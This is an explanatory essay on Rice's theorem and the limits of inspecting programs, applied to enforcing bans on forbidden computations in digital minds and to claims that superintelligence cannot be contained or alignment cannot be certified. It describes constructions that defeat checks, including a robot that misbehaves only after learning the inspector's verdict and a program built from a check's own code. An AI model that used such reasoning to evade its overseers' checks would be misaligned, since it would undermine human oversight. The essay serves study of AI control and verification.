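# Rice's theorem and the checking of programs for forbidden computations

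## Programs, their behaviour and what Rice proved

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the part of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out. According to the theorem, no procedure can take an arbitrary computer program and always determine correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The American logician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral thesis at Syracuse University. Rice (1953) published the theorem in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, with a footnote that traces most of the results to the thesis.

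Programmers mostly encounter the theorem as a limit on automatic bug-finding. It also bears on the more speculative question of whether, if some minds were computer programs, a society could forbid certain computations inside them and enforce the ban by inspecting the programs.

### Two bans and an inspector

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. One reason is the welfare of the minds themselves, since somebody could create, imprison or mistreat them inside a machine without anyone noticing. Another is safety, because they expect advanced AI to speed up innovations that make means of global destruction widely available, and they think criminally intentioned AIs may need close surveillance for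 a time.

Two bans on digital minds serve as examples. The weapons ban forbids a mind to design a weapon in its head. For instance, it may not work out the recipe for a lethal pathogen, even if it never shows the recipe to anyone. The suffering ban forbids a mind to run inside itself another mind that suffers. To enforce the bans, an inspector receives a copy of a mind's code and memory and must judge, before the mind runs any further, whether it would break either ban if it kept running.

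Bostrom and Shulman sketch an inspector of roughly this sort. It is a digital mind with full access to the hardware. It reports whether criminal activity is taking place, then discards its memories of the inspection so that nothing private leaks out. Its source code could be public, so that all parties could verify how it works. Their inspector looks for crimes in progress, but the one considered here must judge what a program will go on to do, which is harder. In this report, a check means any procedure that examines a program before it runs and then clears it, refuses it or abstains.

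The suffering ban targets what Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, named mind crime, which is moral harm that a computation does through its internal workings. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains how this harm could result simply from trying to make accurate predictions. An engineer who wants to predict an airplane's flight more accurately needs a more detailed model, and with enough detail the model starts to look like a simulation of the flight. Similarly, an AI's best model for predicting a man called Fred might be detailed enough to be conscious, without being Fred and perhaps without being human. If the AI considers thousands of hypotheses on which Fred is miserable, running them may create thousands of miserable beings, each of which the AI deletes once the evidence goes against that hypothesis.

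Arbital mentions other routes, such as an AI that simulates alien civilizations in detail, or one that tries out possible future versions of itself. Conscious sub-agents might also arise inside an AI just because they are the most efficient way to do some task, such as allocating memory.

None of this has to be visible from outside. Bostrom and Shulman would let well-off digital actors play characters who suffer, as human actors do, but would not allow a kind of "method acting" in which the performance generates an internal character who really suffers while the actor feels fine. The two performances could look the same to an audience. A mind could also design a weapon without revealing it, so the inspector gets the mind's code and memory as well as a record of what it has said and done.

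### Programs and their properties

A program is a finite text of instructions in some general-purpose programming language. It takes an input, which is also a finite text, such as a number, and either stops and returns an output or runs forever. For example, a program can look for the square root of a whole number by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number whose square equals the input. It returns 3 when the input is 9, but never stops when the input is 10. Such a program computes a partial function, a rule that assigns an output to some inputs and may leave others without one. If every input has an output, the function is total.

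Many programs can compute the same function. One program might double a number n by computing n + n, another by computing 2 × n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* describes how to produce infinitely many more by padding the program with instructions that add some number and then subtract it again.

A semantic (or extensional) property depends only on the function a program computes, so two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. "Returns an even number on every input" is semantic, and both doubling programs have it. A syntactic property is a property of the program's text, which a reader can check without running the program. "Contains a multiplication sign" is syntactic, and only one of the two programs has it. A process property concerns how a computation proceeds, such as "at some point holds the number 7 in memory", and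 programs with the same inputs and outputs may differ in it. Rice's theorem is about semantic properties, and it is far from obvious that suffering is one.

A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is decidable if some procedure always stops with the right yes or no. "Contains a multiplication sign" is decidable, because scanning the text settles it. A property is confirmable if a procedure eventually returns yes for every program that has it and never returns yes for a program that lacks it, though it may run forever on the latter. "Stops on input 10" is confirmable: run the program on 10, and return yes if it stops. (Textbooks use "recursively enumerable" or "computably enumerable" for this.)

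"Procedure" here means anything a computer program could carry out. By the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, this includes every method a person could follow mechanically. An inspector who is a digital mind is also a program, so its methods count as procedures too.

The inspector receives code and memory, while a program is a single text, but this difference doesn't matter because code and memory can be combined into one text. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, analysed a human clerk who calculates on paper but keeps taking breaks. Before each one, the clerk writes a note explaining how to continue. The symbols on the paper followed by the note form a single expression that determines everything the clerk will do next. A paused digital mind is much the same. Its memory corresponds to the paper, and its code, with a marker at the next instruction, corresponds to the note.

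Computability theory has an exact version of this, known as the s-m-n theorem. Write p(x) for whatever program p returns on input x. Suppose that e is a program with two inputs, a memory m and some later input x. Then a simple mechanical procedure turns e and m into a new program, e_m, which takes only x as input and for which

e_m(x) = e(m, x) for every x,

where the two sides are either equal or both without a value. The procedure just writes m into the text of the program as a constant. For the inspector this means that the same code with different memories is a different program. It might be harmless with one set of memories, and with another be halfway through a weapon design.

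### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program stops on a given input. No procedure decides it. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof, which goes as follows.

Suppose there were a procedure H that takes any program p and any input x, always stops, and correctly returns either "stops" or "runs forever". We could then use H to write a program Q. Q takes the text of a program p as input and first runs H on the pair (p, p) to find out whether p would stop if given its own text. (A program can take its own text as input, just as a program that counts letters can count the letters in itself.) Q then goes into an endless loop if H returns "stops", and stops at once if H returns "runs forever".

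When Q runs on its own text, it stops if H returns "runs forever" for that run, and it runs forever if H returns "stops". H is wrong in both cases, but we assumed that H is never wrong, so no such H exists.

If a program halts, anyone can still confirm this by running it and waiting. Hamkins and Nenu point out that a program stuck in a repeating loop can also be recognised, because its whole state eventually matches an earlier one. But no procedure can recognise every program that runs forever without repeating. One of their examples is a program that prints a digit each time it finds a new pair of twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, like 11 and 13. If there are only finitely many such pairs, the program eventually prints its last digit and then searches through larger and larger numbers forever, without repeating a state or finding another pair.

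Textbooks commonly credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu find no halting problem there. Turing's machines run forever by design, writing out the digits of a number, and the word "halt" doesn't appear. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Turing did show that no procedure can decide whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. This is nearly the same problem, because any program can be changed to print a special symbol just before it stops and at no other time, so that it prints the symbol exactly if it stops. A ban on ever printing a given symbol was therefore among the earliest examples of a rule that no procedure can apply correctly to all programs.

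### From halting to Rice's theorem

Suppose a ban forbids programs from outputting some text X, such as the full recipe for a pathogen. A program breaks the ban if it returns X on at least one input. This rule is simpler than the weapons ban or the suffering ban because it concerns only output. It is semantic because if two programs compute the same function and one returns X on some input, so does the other. It is also non-trivial, since the program "return X" breaks the ban and "return 0" doesn't.

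Suppose that a check C decides, for every program, whether it breaks this ban. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program T:

```
T(x):
    run M on w, and throw away whatever it returns
    return X
```

Writing T only requires pasting M and w into a template, so nobody has to understand M or run it. If M stops on w, T reaches its last line and returns X for every input x. Otherwise, T runs forever and returns nothing on any input. So T breaks the ban exactly if M stops on w, and running C on T would settle whether M stops on w, for any M and w. Since no procedure decides the halting problem, C cannot exist.

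Only the value that T returns at the end counts as output here. If everything a program prints along the way also counted, T would have to run M with its printing switched off, in case M itself printed X.

Determining whether even a short T ever outputs the forbidden text can be hard. Let M go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, and his conjecture remained unproved for centuries. With this M, T is only a few lines long, and any inspector can read the forbidden text in its code. But T outputs that text only if M stops, which happens only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

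The same construction works for any non-trivial semantic property P. Let N be a program that never stops on any input, and assume for now that N lacks P. Because P is non-trivial, some program B has it. B is the known violator. Given M and w, build:

```
T(x):
    run M on w, and throw away whatever it returns
    run B on x, and return whatever it returns
```

If M stops on w, then T computes the same function as B. Since B has P and P is semantic, T also has P. If M runs forever on w, then T never returns anything, so it computes the same function as N and lacks P. A procedure that decided P would therefore decide the halting problem.

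The remaining case is that N has P, as it does if P is "never outputs X". The argument then applies to the opposite property, which N lacks, so no procedure decides that property. A procedure that decided P would also decide its opposite, with yes and no swapped, so no procedure decides P either.

The proof relies on the assumption that P is semantic at the step from "T and B compute the same function" to "T has P". That step can fail for a process property, because T does everything that M does before it starts to behave like B. T and B therefore carry out different computations even where their outputs agree.

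Rice took another route to the theorem. He described a program by the set of all outputs it produces over all inputs, and asked which properties of such sets are confirmable. His first theorem is that "contains the number k" is confirmable for any k, which is the rule about outputting X with numbers in place of texts. He then showed that if any of these sets has a confirmable property, some finite set has it too, and so does every larger set that includes that finite set. Intuitively, a procedure that returns yes after a finite time has checked only finitely many outputs, and its answer can't change if more appear later. So every non-trivial confirmable property holds of the set of all numbers, which includes every other set. But if a non-trivial property were decidable, both it and its opposite would be confirmable, so the set of all numbers would have to both have the property and lack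 it.

### How far the theorem reaches

It is natural to suspect that all of this comes from programs that never stop, and that an inspector could avoid it by admitting only programs that are sure to stop on every input. Rice considered this, and found that it doesn't help with questions about the whole set of a program's outputs. The result survives even for the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose length it fixes before entering them. A small change to T shows why:

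```
T′(n):
    run M on w for n steps
    if M stops within those n steps, return X
    otherwise return 0
```

T′ stops on every input, and it returns X on some input exactly when M stops on w. So even for programs that stop on every input, no procedure can decide whether they ever return X. One can, however, decide whether such a program returns X on a particular input, such as 5, by running it on that input.

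Rice's theorem implies that for every check there is a program on which that check fails, either by giving the wrong answer or by never giving one. The order of the quantifiers is easy to get wrong, and the reversed claim, that there is some program on which every check fails, is false. Suppose one check returns "breaks the ban" for every program and another returns "keeps the ban" for every program. One of the two is right about any particular program, though this doesn't help an inspector who doesn't know which. No single program is therefore undecidable, since the word applies only to a whole family of questions that cannot all be answered by one method.

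Turing made a similar observation about his own result. He considered an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in which the nth figure records whether the number n encodes a machine that goes on producing digits forever. No machine can compute this sequence. Turing wrote that, as far as he knew, one might still be able to calculate any given number of its figures, "but not by a uniform process", and that at some point getting further would take an essentially new method. Rice likewise wrote that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

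Some of these methods are very easy. If a program can return a value only through the instruction "return 0", it never outputs X, however complicated the rest of it is. There are infinitely many such programs, and an inspector could clear any of them at a glance.

When a check fails, the program that defeats it depends on the check. Hamkins and Nenu build one for the printing problem. Suppose a check is meant to determine whether any given program, run on any input, will ever print a certain symbol. Their program q takes the text of a program p and runs the check on whether p would print the symbol if given its own text. If the check answers no, q prints the symbol, and if it answers yes, q stops without printing it. When q runs on its own text, any answer the check gives about that run is therefore wrong. If the check never answers, q waits forever and prints nothing, and the check has failed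 by not giving an answer.

An inspector who learns about q can add it to a list of exceptions, but the check together with the list is a new check, with a new q. No finite list can cover every failure. If a check failed on only finitely many programs, combining it with a table of the right answers for those programs would decide the property, which Rice's theorem rules out. This argument requires only that such a table exists, not that anyone knows the right answers. Every check for a non-trivial semantic property therefore fails on infinitely many programs, though these may be rare among the programs people actually write.

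## The case that no inspector can enforce such a ban

The argument that no inspector can enforce these bans combines Rice's theorem with two claims. The first is that a digital mind able to follow written instructions can run any program, so the inspector may have to judge any program. The second is that the bans apply to what a mind does, regardless of how its code is written. If both are true, every method of checking fails on some programs, however clever the inspector is and however long the check takes.

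Approving only one design of mind would not help, because the same code with different memories is a different program. If the code can carry out instructions held in memory, then for every program M and input w there can be a mind whose memories contain instructions to run M on w and then design a weapon. Even an inspector who knows the code completely would have to determine whether M halts on w, which is the halting problem.

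Defining suffering, or designing something in one's head, is a separate problem. To examine the argument without relying on that problem, we can assume that the forbidden act is a definite event X that an observer with full access to the machine would recognise when it happened.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca et al. (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, argued along these lines about AI systems far more capable than people. Their construction is the template from the proof of Rice's theorem, with an act in place of an output:

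```
T:
    run M on w, without touching anything outside
    harm humans
```

T harms humans if and only if M stops on w, so, as before, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will harm humans. The proof doesn't need a definition of harm, only that some program is harmful and that running M in isolation is not.

They then move from harm to containment. A universal Turing machine can run any program, given its text. They assume that a superintelligence will contain a program that includes everything such a machine can execute, and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. They argue that strict containment would require simulating such a program, which is impossible in theory and in practice, and conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

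This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The proof rules out a general method for telling harmful programs from harmless ones, but containing a program doesn't always require one. A superintelligence that nobody switches on does no harm, and we can know that without simulating it. We also can't infer from undecidability alone how much a society would give up by containing more programs than it needs to. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes the mild objection that the argument doesn't rule out practical work on safety. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes that Rice's theorem covers such traits in general.

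### Robots and minds that change themselves

Rice's theorem is about programs that take one input and then either stop with an output or run forever. A mind keeps taking in new input, responds to it fairly promptly, and has no final output. The theorem has a counterpart for machines of this kind, which Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) proved in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*.

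Their robot runs in an endless cycle of reading its sensors, carrying out a limited number of instructions, and either acting or idling. Its behaviour is the set of all endless streams of inputs and responses it can produce, and it keeps a rule if every stream does. Suppose an idle robot keeps a rule that some other robot, N, breaks. We can then build a robot that idles while it simulates M on w, a few steps per cycle, and turns into N if M stops. This robot is never late with a response, and it breaks the rule if and only if M stops on w. If idling breaks the rule, we start instead with a robot that keeps the rule and make it idle forever if M stops. Either way, a procedure that decides from a robot's program whether it keeps the rule would also decide the halting problem.

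The proof assumes that robots can run any computation in the background, or have an outside computer run it for them. It also assumes that the rule is what Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call regular. This means that a robot can't turn a violation into compliance by idling for a while first, and that if idling forever breaks the rule, it still does so whatever the robot did beforehand. "Never do X" is regular, but "file a report at least once" is not, since a robot that has filed its report may idle forever. They say that acting legally is easily seen to be regular, which is doubtful, because the law includes many duties that a person can finish, like filing a tax return. These duties are no easier to check, though, because a robot could file its report only if M stops, and the inspector would then have to determine whether M stops.

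Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also consider an inspector who reads the robot's program, chooses inputs for it, watches how it responds for a finite time, and then answers yes or no. They prove that no such inspector is always right, even one that can do things no program can. Their robot waits for the verdict and misbehaves only if the verdict is yes, so it must be able to find out the verdict. If the inspector is a program, the robot can do this by running a copy of it. But an inspector with powers beyond any program's could prevent this by keeping its verdict secret.

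They go too far when they write that their results rule out "ethical governors", systems meant to keep a robot from acting unethically while it operates. A governor could sit between the robot and its motors and replace X with idling whenever the robot is about to do X. The robot would then never do X. The theorems are about predicting violations, which this governor doesn't need to do because it only has to recognise a violation when the robot is about to commit it.

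Two preprints from 2026 extend the argument to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no check can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound check never clears a forbidden program, a complete check clears every permitted one, and a tractable check has a running time that doesn't grow too fast as programs get larger.

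Half of the argument is that no tractable check can be both sound and complete. For systems that can run any program, this follows from Rice's theorem, since a sound and complete check would decide the property. Agarwal concedes that language models in use don't strictly qualify, because they have finite numerical precision and can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. For these models, the argument relies instead on a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly solve every instance of such a problem.

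The other half, that a sound and tractable check cannot be complete, doesn't apply to an inspector who reads the code. Agarwal's example is a family of tiny systems, each with a threshold θ between 0 and 1. A system returns 1 for inputs above its threshold and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with thresholds 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a checker who tests only inputs outside that range can't tell them apart. But anyone who reads the code can see θ and compare it with 0.05. The proof treats a check as a series of test inputs, even though Agarwal defines a check as something that receives the system itself.

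Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of 32 hidden units, trained to return at least 0.5 everywhere on a square of inputs. A sound checking method certified this for up to 49% of the square, but not for the whole square. Agarwal presents this as confirmation, but the network reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so it may have broken the rule somewhere in the square. In that case, the method was right not to certify the whole square.

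In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) assumes a system that can run any program and also rewrites its own code, and asks whether anyone can tell if such a system, safe now, will still be safe after its next rewrite. The main theorem is that, for certain kinds of rewriting, no procedure can decide for every program whether a rewrite preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only "narrow" AI, which no longer changes what it computes, can have a lasting certificate of safety.

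The preprint's own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, "safe" means stopping on every input, and the rewrite turns every program into one that returns a value on no input except possibly 0. No program is safe after that rewrite, so anyone who knows that a program is safe now also knows that it won't be safe afterwards. The only hard question is whether it is safe now. A system can also be certifiable while it keeps changing what it computes. For example, if its successive versions return 2n, 4n, 6n and so on, it always returns an even number.

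Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would have to be a general AI too, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This bears on Bostrom and Shulman's inspector, which is itself a digital mind. The argument is a fair warning against handing inspection to minds that nobody has examined. As a theorem, though, it assumes that each supervisor also keeps rewriting itself, so it doesn't cover an inspector with fixed, public code.

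### Which side of a ban can be confirmed

Rice's theorem implies that every check fails on some program, but not whether that program violates the ban or complies with it. The Rice–Shapiro theorem, named after Rice and Norman Shapiro, extends Rice's result about sets of outputs to functions and gives more detail. If a semantic property is confirmable, a function has it exactly when some finite part of the function has it. A finite part is a table listing finitely many inputs with their outputs. "Returns X on some input" meets this condition because a table with one entry is enough. "Stops on every input" doesn't, because no finite table covers every input. "Never returns X" doesn't meet it either, because the empty table never returns X and is a finite part of every function. If the property were confirmable, every function would therefore have it.

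The proof uses the fact that no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does. If one could, running it alongside the program being tested would decide the halting problem.

Suppose a confirmable property holds for a function f but not for some function g that agrees with f wherever f is defined and is also defined on other inputs. We can write a program that computes f while running M on w in the background, and switches to computing g if M stops. This program has the property exactly when M runs forever on w, so confirming the property would confirm that M runs forever.

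Suppose instead that the property holds of f but of no finite part of f. We can write a program that, on input n, runs M on w for n steps, then loops forever if M has stopped and otherwise returns f(n). If M runs forever, this program computes f. If M stops, the program returns nothing for large n, so it computes only a finite part of f and lacks the property. Confirming that the program has the property would again confirm that M runs forever.

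Pérez-Acle (2026), in the preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, extends this from outputs to visible actions. He imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook of permitted programs and another of forbidden ones, and must back every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a simple procedure can verify. For example, a certificate that a program does X could be the number of steps it takes to do X, which anyone can verify by running the program for that many steps. Such a rulebook can describe a set of programs if and only if membership in the set is confirmable.

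Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1 applies this to three rules, for programs with no limit on their running time. An inspector can confirm a violation of "never do X" by running the program until it does X, but no method can confirm compliance in every case. A program that runs a Turing machine M on input w and then does X complies exactly if M runs forever on w. Pérez-Acle credits this construction to Alfonseca et al.

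For the other two rules, nobody can confirm either compliance or violation in general. One rule requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. Two reports that have matched so far may still differ later, and if one stops growing, nobody can tell in general whether it has ended or is just slow. The other rule requires a program to eventually answer every request. Past answers don't guarantee the next one, and an answer that hasn't come yet may still come.

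Theorem 2 gives the general reason. A finite record is a list of what a program has visibly done, up to some point, on finitely many inputs. If membership in a set of programs depends only on visible behaviour, the set is confirmable if and only if some procedure can list finite records such that the set contains exactly the programs whose behaviour starts with one of them. Once a program has done X, that stays on the record whatever it does later. But no record can show that a program will never do X, because X might be the next thing it does.

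It follows that no general method can confirm that a program falls on the same side of a rule as the silent program, which runs forever without visibly doing anything. Every other program only adds to what the silent program does, so a record that admitted the silent program would admit every program. A ban permits doing nothing, so the silent program complies with it. Therefore, no general method can confirm compliance with a ban on visible behaviour if some program breaks that ban.

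An inspector of digital minds must establish that a mind will never do X before letting it run any further, but no general method exists for this. The inspector can confirm that a mind does X by running it until it does. If X is the suffering of a simulated person, however, that test causes the suffering the ban exists to prevent.

Pérez-Acle again uses a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and does X only if it finds one. If the conjecture is false, the program will eventually do X, and the number of steps it takes is the certificate. If the conjecture is true, the program complies, but running it can never show that. Mathematicians have checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but a larger even number could still be one.

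In Pérez-Acle's simulations, the Goldbach program passed every time-limited test, from 10 steps to a million. A similar program, which searched for a square of at least one million, did X at step 1,001. A gatekeeper needs a proof of Goldbach's conjecture to clear the Goldbach program. Someone may find that proof, but no sound rulebook has a certificate for every compliant program.

### A compliant program that the rulebook misses

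Pérez-Acle also shows, in Proposition 3.10, how to construct a compliant program that a given rulebook misses. Take any sound rulebook of permitted programs, meaning one that never certifies a forbidden program, and write this:

```
q:
    go through all possible certificates, one by one
    if one of them certifies q under this rulebook, do X
```

(Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own text in this way.) If the rulebook had a certificate for q, then q would eventually find it and do X, and the rulebook would have certified a forbidden program. Since the rulebook is sound, there is no such certificate. So q searches forever and never does X, which makes it a permitted program that the rulebook does not certify. The text of q consists of the rulebook's procedure for verifying certificates plus a fixed amount of extra code, so if the procedure takes n bits, q takes n bits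 plus a constant.

Even a generous rulebook has this gap. Suppose it permits a program whenever the standard axioms of mathematics prove that the program never does X, with the proof as the certificate. Then q searches for a proof that q never does X, and does X if it finds one. If the axioms prove only true statements of this kind, no such proof exists, so "q never does X" is true but the axioms can't prove it. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. People who trust the axioms can conclude from this argument that q never does X and add q to the rulebook, but the same construction then gives another program that never does X and that the enlarged rulebook doesn't permit.

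Pérez-Acle built q for four simple, sound checks, each 64 to 409 characters long. The extra code was 938 to 949 characters long, so each q was several times longer than its check. "About n bits" is therefore a fair description only when the rulebook is large. None of the checks certified its q, and no q did X within 100,000 steps.

His printed proof needs a repair where it covers the rule that a program must answer every request. There, q is supposed to return 0 if it finds no certificate, but a search that never ends never returns anything. Having q search only the first n certificates on input n is enough to fix this. The proof for bans doesn't have this problem.

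### "All programs" and "this program"

One reply is that an inspector needs verdicts only on the minds that come before it, not on every program. There will only ever be finitely many of those, and a table of correct answers exists for any finite collection of programs.

Pérez-Acle discusses such tables. A correct table exists for all programs up to a million characters, and another for all programs up to two million. But no procedure can take a length and produce the matching table, because it would then decide the question for every program. So the tables' existence doesn't help an inspector who has no way to fill them in. An inspector may well be able to fill in the few rows needed, though, using methods that suit those particular programs.

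Defenders of the impossibility argument can answer that a ban is a standing rule, so the people who adopt it don't know which minds the inspector will have to check. Some may come from people who have studied how the inspector works. Bostrom and Shulman would make the inspector's code public so that everyone could trust it, but anyone who has the code of a sound check can also produce q from it mechanically. People can therefore write programs with the check in mind, and its designers can't count on getting only easy ones. This seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust any claim that an inspector never fails.

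But submitting q doesn't get around the ban if the check is sound and the inspector refuses every program that the check hasn't cleared by some deadline. The inspector refuses q, which would never have done X anyway, so the author of q has shown only that the check makes a false refusal. None of these theorems helps anyone get a forbidden program past a sound check, and an inspector could enforce the ban perfectly by refusing every program.

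An inspector can therefore enforce such a ban, and the claim that none can is false if taken literally. The theorems support the weaker claim that no inspector can enforce the ban on arbitrary programs without sometimes rejecting a program that would have complied, or never reaching a decision on it.

When a check refuses ordinary software, its developer can usually rewrite it, but a paused mind that the inspector won't clear stays paused. If digital minds matter morally, that may be one of the worst things an inspector could do to an innocent one. A mind with years of experience also has memories that nobody wrote to be easy to inspect, so it may be hard to clear even if it runs no forbidden computation. The strongest form of the impossibility argument is therefore that a strict inspector would keep innocent minds from running. How many there would be doesn't follow from the theorems. Pérez-Acle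 points out that his results describe the worst case and give no probability of harm, and he does not regard gatekeeping as hopeless.

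## Whether suffering and weapon design are the kind of property the theorem covers

Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties, which are determined by the function a program computes. In *Trilemma of Consciousness*, a short mailing-list post, LaForge (2017) applied the theorem to minds and concluded that either every program is conscious, or none is, or no procedure can decide which ones are. His argument assumes that consciousness is a semantic property. The theorem covers suffering, or designing a weapon in one's head, only if that property is semantic too.

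### Same replies, different workings

Suppose a program simulates a person in distress. It reads the first 1,000 characters of a message, in an alphabet of 30 characters, works out what the person would say, returns that reply and stops. There are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible messages, so another program could in principle contain a table of all of them, each with the reply the simulated person would give. No real computer could store this table, but Rice's theorem covers programs of any size.

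The two programs compute the same function. If suffering were a semantic property, either both would suffer or neither would. But the table program only finds the message in its list and copies out the reply next to it. Tomasik's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* considers a robot that works from such a table and bursts into tears when insulted. He thinks the insult probably hasn't made it suffer, because consciousness lies in running the right algorithm, and the robot only looks up the answer that the algorithm would have given.

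Whoever compiled the table may have had to run the simulated person once for every entry, which could have caused an enormous amount of suffering. But that suffering would have happened before the table program started, and the inspector has to judge what a program will do when it runs.

*On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness* (Hertel, 2025) gives a simpler pair of programs. One immediately accepts every input. The other first runs the quickest computation that produces consciousness, then accepts every input. They compute the same function, but only one is ever conscious. A programmer could likewise put a conscious computation at the start of a word processor without changing its output. If some computations suffer, then every computable function has a program that suffers while computing it, so a list of harmless functions would not be enough to enforce the suffering ban.

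The weapons ban works the same way. If one mind replies "no comment" to every question, and another gives the same reply after working out the recipe for a pathogen and wiping it from memory, only the second breaks the ban. Matthew Fox, in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, describes a similar Turing machine, which moves to an empty part of its tape, writes down a classified text, erases it, and then does whatever some harmless machine would do. Anyone watching the tape could read the text, although the machine never outputs it.

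Both bans therefore seem to be about process properties, which are properties of how a computation runs internally. For weapons, this follows from the wording of the ban, which covers a design that the mind never shows to anyone, but whether it is true of suffering depends on what suffering is.

### What theories of mind imply

On a behavioural view, suffering is just a disposition to act in certain ways, such as crying out or trying to get away. A lookup table that gives the same responses as a simulated person would then suffer as much as the person does. Suffering would be a semantic property, so Rice's theorem would apply, or Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's version of it if the mind keeps interacting with the world. Anyone who finds it absurd that a lookup table could suffer has a reason to reject this view.

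Computational functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on which computation a system carries out, whatever the system is made of. In a common argument for it, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing your neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. You would go on thinking and talking as before, and it's hard to believe that your experience would fade while you noticed nothing. Under functionalism, suffering is a process property rather than a syntactic one, because programs with very different texts can carry out the same computation. Tomasik wouldn't much mind if someone replaced a part of a brain far from the core of conscious processing with a different algorithm that gave the same results, but he admits that the core has no sharp boundary.

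Other theories tie consciousness to the physical system. Integrated information theory identifies it with a kind of causal integration among a system's parts, and its proponents say that an ordinary computer has hardly any, whatever program it runs. According to John Searle's biological naturalism, brains produce consciousness through their biology, and a simulated brain is no more conscious than a simulated storm is wet. If a theory of this kind is true and ordinary chips lack what it requires, no program running on them suffers. The property is trivial for those chips, and an inspector can correctly answer "no suffering" for every program without reading its code. The suffering ban would then restrict what hardware people may build.

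Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, reach a similar conclusion about chips from the more general premise that consciousness is dynamically relevant, meaning that a conscious system develops differently over time from how it would without consciousness. A heavy box in the boot of a car is dynamically relevant in this sense because it changes how the car moves, while the colour of the seats is not. But manufacturers test chip designs and finished chips to make sure that they do exactly what the specification says, and the chips themselves suppress deviations. So if consciousness had to show up as a deviation, it couldn't occur in an AI running on such chips.

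Kleiner and Ludwig say they haven't established the premise. They find it plausible partly because experiments on consciousness rely on what people report, and these reports would not be evidence about consciousness if consciousness made no difference to them. A functionalist can accept this and still reject the conclusion about chips. If being conscious is carrying out a certain computation, then a chip that carries it out exactly as specified is conscious.

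In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used the reliance on reports to argue against integrated information theory. They called this the unfolding argument. For any neural network with feedback loops, one can build a larger network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over any fixed period. According to integrated information theory, the network with loops may be conscious but the unfolded one isn't. Both would give the same reports, so no experiment based on reports could confirm this difference. Doerig and colleagues concluded that theories of this kind are either false or outside science.

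The unfolding argument can also be used against the claim that the lookup table doesn't suffer, since the table would pass every behavioural test that the simulated person passes. But two systems may differ in whether they suffer even if we can't tell from their behaviour which one does. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that only inputs and outputs matter, which would make suffering a semantic property and bring back Rice's theorem. We also have evidence beyond behaviour that other people are conscious, because their brains resemble ours.

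This leaves functionalism as the view under which enforcing the suffering ban depends most on inspecting programs. Rice's theorem, as Rice stated it, doesn't apply under that view.

### Fox on machines in general

Fox argues more broadly that Rice's theorem doesn't cover most of what people want from intelligent machines, because intelligence and morality both depend on speed. Nobody would have called ChatGPT intelligent if it had taken a year over each reply. If a self-driving bus full of schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car, its program must decide in time. A program that nearly always takes too long isn't moral, whatever it would eventually have decided. But any program can be slowed down without changing the function it computes, so a trait that limits running time is never semantic. Fox concludes that Alfonseca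 et al. were wrong to apply Rice's theorem to such traits, which may turn out to be decidable.

He is right about the theorem, but there's little hope of decidability here. Let A be a fast, intelligent program, and take any program M and input w:

```
T(x):
    run M on w for as many steps as x has characters
    if M has stopped, return nonsense
    otherwise, return what A returns on x
```

T is only slightly slower than A. If M runs forever on w, T always gives A's reply. If M halts on w, T returns nonsense for every input beyond a certain length. If a program can still count as intelligent when it is slightly slow, but not when it returns nonsense for every long input, then T is intelligent exactly when M runs forever on w. A procedure that recognised intelligent programs would therefore decide the halting problem.

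Fox uses the machine that writes a classified text and then erases it to show that being "contained" isn't a semantic property, because a contained machine must not leak classified information even while it works. If we take this to mean that the machine never writes a certain text X on its tape, then deciding whether a machine is contained is essentially Turing's printing problem. Here too, no procedure can decide the question for every machine, even though the property isn't semantic.

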